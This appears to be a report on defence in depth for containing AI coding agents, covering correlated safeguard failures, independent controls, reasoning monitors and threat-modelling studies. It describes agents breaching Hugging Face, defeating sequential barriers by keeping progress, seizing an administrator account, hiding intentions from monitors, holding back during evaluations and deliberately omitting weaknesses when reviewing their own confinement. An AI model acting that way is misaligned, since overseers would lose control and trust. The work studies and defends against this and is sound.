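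Analysts group components by what they have in common, such as design, manufacturer, environment and maintenance. Components that differ in some of these ways can still fail for the same reason. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, pumps driven by electric motors and pumps driven by turbines both failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft. The NRC also admits that putting different types of diesel generator in separate groups is optimistic, since they probably still share maintenance practices and surroundings. In the example company, the network lead owns both entry 4 and entry 5, so one misunderstanding could make both wrong.

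Software engineers hoped that if separate teams wrote programs to the same specification, the versions would fail independently and the others would outvote a mistake in one. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes that Knight and Leveson tested this assumption and found that it did not hold. Separate teams can still make mistakes on the same hard part of a problem.

Something similar happens with safeguards meant to stop a model from producing harmful answers. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* summarises a test of seven such layers on one model. In all fifteen measurable pairs, the two layers tended to fail on the same attacks, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributes 71% of this association to how hard each kind of harmful behaviour was to bring out of the undefended model. The researchers had expected the cause to be the model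 that all the safeguards were built around. The cause of the rest is unsettled.

These experiments covered chat safeguards, so their figures don't apply to containers and mirrors. But they suggest that buying a different product for each layer may not be enough, because some of the shared failure can come from the attacker's goal.

Designers who multiply the layers' bypass rates can at least avoid presenting the result as an estimate. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, calculates that an attack would get past four layers 0.045% of the time if the layers were independent. Its inputs are themselves estimates from the literature, but it sensibly labels the result an "idealized best case".

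### OpenAI's principle and a single attacker

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that companies should address each security objective with "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" covering prevention, detection and mitigation. It added that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. Nuclear safety has long had a similar rule. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) quotes the NRC's definition of defence in depth, under which "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon".

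The principle is sound, but OpenAI gives no test for whether two controls are independent. Independence requires more of these controls than of reactor pumps, because an agent can study every control and choose the order in which to attack them.

Each control should require a different ability to defeat. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends giving barriers different technologies, signal paths and power sources, which protects well against shared faults. Two firewalls from different makers are unlikely to contain the same flaw, but an agent that is good at finding flaws can look for one in each, so both firewalls still depend on the same capability assumption. OpenAI's two layers of network isolation may likewise have separate settings but both depend on the model being unable to exploit network software.

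No single account should be able to switch off both controls either. OpenAI tells companies to assume that models may attack "the control environment itself", meaning the systems that staff use to manage the controls. If the example company manages its firewall and its credential store from one administrator's account, an agent that takes over that account defeats both controls. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI agents within the law, would go further and spread safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations. That may be too expensive for a company with one small network team, except to protect its most valuable assets.

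Finally, success against one control shouldn't make the next one easier. OpenAI writes that with independent controls, a group of agents "must simultaneously circumvent the full suite". That is true only if the agents lose their progress when they fail. Suppose agents face three independent barriers in sequence, and each attempt on a barrier has a 3% chance of success.

| What happens after a failed attempt | Chance of passing all three barriers |
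|---|---|
| The agent starts again from the first barrier, and gets 100 tries at the whole sequence | 0.27% |
| The agent keeps the barriers it has passed, and gets 100 attempts in total | 58% |

The barriers are equally good in both rows and have nothing in common. To stay close to the first row, the company has to undo the agent's gains, for example by rebuilding containers and hosts from clean copies and replacing keys often. It can also try to notice the agent's first success before its second, which is why OpenAI's principle includes detection.

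Detection is most useful when it relies on a different inability in the model than the other controls do. OpenAI now has automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, and estimates in hindsight that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These monitors depend on the model being unable to hide its intentions in its reasoning, which is a different skill from finding flaws in a mirror.

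Different skills can still improve together. A new model may be better at both finding flaws and persuasion, so installing it can be a common cause of failure. Skills do not always improve together, though. GPT-6 Astra improved greatly at network attacks but hardly at all at evasion. Controls that test different skills therefore give some protection, and the company can get more by making one layer physical, for example by requiring an engineer to press a button before each release.

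### Whether a well-measured assumption can be shared

A defender of the design might reply that sharing an assumption does no harm if the assumption is safe. For example, much of a company's security, from logins to backups, may rest on the assumption that nobody can break a few standard ciphers. Few designers would add a second kind of protection in case somebody did, because the evidence for the assumption is strong and attackers are very far from being able to break the ciphers. A shared assumption is also easier to monitor, because there is only one capability to test and one set of warning signs to watch.

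Records of real failures give this reply some support. The NRC had been using the same common-cause figures for similar equipment in different reactor units as for equipment within one unit. A preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021 found that only about 10% involved similar components in different units. The handbook therefore now tells analysts to multiply the cross-unit figures by 0.1 until better ones are available, and to check how much their results depend on that choice.

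So the reply is right in principle but hard to apply to finding software flaws. The NRC has 33 years of records on equipment that changes slowly, whereas the example company may replace its model several times a year. The model's skill at finding flaws in package servers is also poorly measured, and AISI's results suggest that the strongest current models may leave no margin.

The margin also has to be wider than people might expect. In the illustrative figures, the probability of three independent failures is 0.0027%, or about one in 37,000. The shared ability remains the larger risk until the company is confident that the chance of the model having it is lower than that. A company may accept more risk, but it should set its limit for the combined failure, because the figures for single controls look much more reassuring.

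Controls that rely on the same evaluation also share the assumption that it measured the model's capability accurately. If the owners of the store, the container and the mirror all cite one evaluation, and the testers gave the model too little time or the model held back, all three entries lose their support. The inverted register should therefore also list evaluations, so that an owner who finds a fault in one can see every control that relies on it.

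Testing the controls together is better than combining three separate results. OpenAI plans to have its own models regularly attack its research environment, looking for weaknesses across software, supporting services and configuration. The example company could do this on a small scale by giving the agent a copy of the segment and a dummy credential, then counting the runs in which it gets the credential out. If the agent failed in all 300 valid runs, the 95% upper bound on that model's success rate against the combined controls would be about 1%. This is much higher than 0.012%, but it is based on evidence and doesn't assume that the controls fail independently.

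## How well threat modelling finds assumptions in practice

A register's value depends on how many assumptions the analysts miss. Researchers have measured how many threats people miss, mostly in studies of students, but they have much less evidence about missed assumptions.

### STRIDE with 57 students

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, reports on 57 master's students observed in 14 teams over three years of a university course. The teams applied STRIDE to a digital newspaper system, with about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of typical threats. The researchers decided which of those threats applied before marking the teams' reports. In the third year, the system also had login and permission controls.

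| | First two years (10 teams) | Third year (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Share of applicable threats missed | 64% | 69% |

The rate of 1.8 an hour covers only the time spent finding threats. Writing them up took about as long again and halved the rate to 0.9.

The students missed about two thirds of the threats even though the catalogue they were using listed all of them, so lack of imagination can't explain the misses. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the number of applicable threats overwhelmed the teams. Threats outside the catalogue didn't count as missed, so the true share missed may be higher.

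The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty and did not seem to realise how much they had overlooked. Teams that spent longer did not find more.

The researchers scored threats and treated assumptions mainly as an input. In the first two years, they supplied three assumptions, including one that the system kept no logs, and only two teams added one of their own. Many of the wrong threats came from misreading the supplied assumptions.

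The third year offers a little evidence about hidden assumptions, because the teams wrote security requirements both before and after using STRIDE. Before, all four assumed the system could identify its users, although the researchers had asked them to specify how. They also didn't consider that faulty software might let somebody get around the permissions. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess and for extra protection in case the permissions failed, and some wanted to encrypt stored data against an insider. The negation test does something similar for S2. But there were only four teams and no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from spending longer on the system.

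### Later experiments

*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) tested two ways of going through the diagram. 110 students, in 27 teams, applied STRIDE either to one element at a time or to pairs of elements that exchange data. The teams that took one element at a time found 62% of the threats and those that took pairs found 49%, a statistically significant difference. About 40% of what each group reported was wrong.

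*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* repeated the comparison with 45 students in 22 teams.

| Correct threats per hour | One element at a time | Pairs of elements |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 4.35 | 3.27 |
| Replication | 2.5 | 3.57 |

The two variants' order reversed in the replication, but neither difference was statistically significant. The replication also tested whether the variants were equivalent and could not show that they were, so whether one is better remains open. Its teams were smaller and had about half as much time, which may explain why 57% to 60% of the threats they identified were wrong. The replication didn't count missed threats, so it could not check the original experiment's one clear result.

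There is less evidence from working engineers. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* reports two case studies by Tuma and colleagues with 15 practitioners at two automotive organisations. Teams using ordinary STRIDE and teams using eSTRIDE found the same number of threats in the time available, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. That is a good reason to use eSTRIDE for finding threats, but the study did not measure how many capability assumptions eSTRIDE's shortcuts hide.

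*Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) describes a planned replication that would come closer to measuring assumptions. It would compare analyses of the same diagram by students of different genders, nationalities and specialisations. One outcome is whether the students' assumptions concern security or the system's ordinary functions. The paper contains no results. The experiment would show what kinds of assumption people write down, but not what share of the hidden assumptions they find.

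The study of 640 assumptions has the same limit, because it classified what participants wrote without a list of what they should have written. None of these experiments therefore measured recall for assumptions, and the finding that participants found 36% of threats can't be assumed to apply to assumptions. Recall for assumptions could be lower, because participants had a catalogue of threats but nobody has a comparable catalogue of assumptions. It could also be higher, because one assumption often lies behind many threats, so analysts have several chances to notice it.

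### Language models as assistants

*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) reports a pilot in which 41 students judged whether given threats were real. Each student saw ten real threats and ten bogus ones. Some also had a data flow diagram, advice from GPT-3.5, or both.

| Help available | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, of 10 | Correct judgements, of 20 |
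|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and model | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Guessing would give about ten correct judgements. Students who had GPT-3.5's advice accepted more threats of both kinds, and all of them accepted its first answer. The groups were small and the model is long out of date, but people might accept a better model's first answer even more readily.

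The researchers decided which threats were bogus, and such scoring can penalise students for discovering an assumption. For example, they classed the threat that an outsider could submit code to a repository as bogus because GitHub lets owners switch on rules that prevent this. If the scenario didn't specify that the rules were on, a student who accepted the threat had noticed an unstated configuration assumption and lost a mark for it.

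*Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Mbaka, 2025) summarises a later experiment with four groups, in which some extra material was no better than none, and diagrams and model advice were equally useful. *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate experiment with 98 students. A data flow diagram did not significantly improve their judgements when they also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between parts. All three experiments tested how people judged threats that somebody else had listed, so they don't show that diagrams or models are useless for finding new ones.

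Tests of models working alone often start from a finished list too. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) gave five models the names of six network threats and asked which STRIDE categories each belonged to. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested eight models in 52 configurations on a similar task for 5G networks. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling, and some outputs were invalid. Finding the assumption under S5 is a different task from sorting threats into six categories, because the model has to notice something missing from a sentence.

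*ThreatForest* (2026) goes further and has models draft whole attack trees. Three other model raters, each looking for different faults, score the trees. A fourth model checks the scores and can lower them for a specific defect but can't raise them, and human experts review the outcome. A judge from a different model family came within one level of the panel on 97.6% of the graded ratings. This agreement shows that the raters are consistent, but two model families can miss the same attack. The paper doesn't measure how often the drafting models generate threats that don't apply.

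A post on the Shostack + Friends blog also raises concerns about accuracy and completeness, but suggests that a model might do better than untrained people or no threat modelling at all. Those are the realistic alternatives for many companies. A draft that misses half the assumptions is better than a design document that lists none, as long as nobody mistakes the draft for a complete analysis.

### When the model helps to analyse its own controls

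The example company might well ask its coding agent to review the design that confines it, because the agent can already read the repositories. But the analysts are treating that agent as an adversarial insider. An engineer can check any weakness it reports in the mirror, but if it doesn't mention the mirror, nobody can tell whether it judged the mirror safe, overlooked it or deliberately kept quiet.

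An honest model can also have blind spots. *ThreatForest* acknowledges that a model judging another model's output may share its blind spots, and the problem is likely to be worse when both are the same model. Once deployed as an agent, a model may still find an attack that it would never have listed when reviewing a document. It may read the document only once, whereas an agent gets thousands of runs and can learn which actions the network allows.

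The company can still use the agent's help if it lets the agent add entries to the register but never delete, dismiss or rate them. People should write their own list first, because the students in the pilot readily accepted a model's first answer. The company should also limit how many entries the agent may add, because reviewers could miss a serious weakness in a long list of plausible but trivial ones. A model from another developer can then do a second review. It would probably share fewer of the agent's errors, though it would not remove the problem.

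To look for deliberate omissions, a company can give the agent two copies of a design, one described as confining the agent itself and the other as confining a competitor's model. If the agent lists fewer weaknesses in the first copy over many runs, the company should stop using it for this work. Equal lists would be only mildly reassuring, since the agent might recognise the test.

### Criticisms and replies

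Critics of threat modelling often object that analysts miss threats they cannot imagine. The student results suggest that analysts also miss many threats that are evident in the material they are given, a problem that is easier to fix by adding teams. If each team independently finds 36% of the threats, two teams together would find 59% (1 − 0.64²) and three would find 74%. Real teams would gain less from working together, because some threats are easier to see than others and their findings would overlap more. Extra teams may not help at all with an ability that no model has yet shown, and the objection has no complete answer.

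Another complaint is that teams fill in the tables as a formality. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, one team reported 70 threats, of which 63 were wrong. At least one team in each group filled its table with threat categories but left out descriptions or assumptions, despite repeated warnings. Participants also found the work tedious. A company can reduce this problem by rejecting any register entry that doesn't state a failure condition.

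Yskout and colleagues found that revising an old threat model often meant repeating the whole process, which took experts an average of 69 hours per project. They consider it essential to document assumptions and the reasons for them, so that the next team can work faster. They also say that a main benefit of threat modelling is the shared understanding people gain in the sessions, which a team that only fills in tables would miss.

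Diagrams and published designs also leave out important details. In a position paper, van den Berghe, Joosen and their co-authors argue that data flow diagrams represent several things inadequately, including security concepts and where each part of a system runs. Analysts inside a company can ask about missing details, such as where the example's credential store is located. Outsiders reading a published design usually can't, so they can produce good questions but cannot establish that the system is safe.

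The most serious criticism of threat modelling is that its results depend heavily on who does it. The first ten teams that Scandariato and colleagues observed found between 13% and 96% of the applicable threats, although the teams chose different parts of the system to analyse. Yskout and colleagues placed threat modelling at the lowest of five maturity levels, partly because it relies heavily on individual experience. Hiring more experienced people may not solve this, since expertise had only a small effect in the automotive case studies.

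Disagreement between teams does provide some information about what both have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals turn up in two separate catches, and the same formula works for lists:

estimated total = (number found by team A × number found by team B) ÷ number found by both

If the teams find 12 and 10 assumptions, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every assumption is equally easy to find. Neither is likely to be true, so the real number missed is probably higher.

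### A test with planted assumptions

A better experiment would give several teams the same AI security design, with hidden assumptions known to the organisers. The organisers could build a small working copy of the system and check that the design depends on each assumption by making that assumption false. For example, they could give a tester control of the mirror and see whether the tester can reach the internet. The answer key would then depend less on expert opinion. The design should also include some sentences that look suspicious but contain no hidden assumptions.

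Suppose the organisers plant 24 assumptions, and one team spends 30 hours producing 20 entries. Twelve entries match planted assumptions, three are real assumptions that the organisers had not noticed, and five are false. A second team also finds 12 of the planted assumptions, including eight that the first team found.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Planted assumptions found ÷ all planted | 12 ÷ 24 = 50% |
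| False entries | False entries ÷ all entries | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% |
| Agreement | Planted assumptions both teams found ÷ those either found | 8 ÷ 16 = 50% |
| Hours | Hours spent ÷ correct entries | 30 ÷ 15 = 2 hours each |

The organisers should report recall separately for each kind of assumption, since a team could otherwise score well overall by finding only configuration errors. They should also give only partial credit to a capability entry that doesn't state a level and conditions.

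The work an experiment takes depends mainly on the number of teams. In the first two years of the student study, recall had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If that holds here, an experiment would need about 11 teams per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point difference between two methods. Detecting a 15-point difference would take about 44 teams per method, or 2,640 hours in total at 30 hours a team. A first experiment should therefore compare methods that differ greatly, such as ordinary STRIDE and STRIDE followed by the negation test. Later experiments could add help from an unrelated model and from the model that the design confines.

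Each round would need a new design, because once the organisers publish an answer key, developers may train later models on it.
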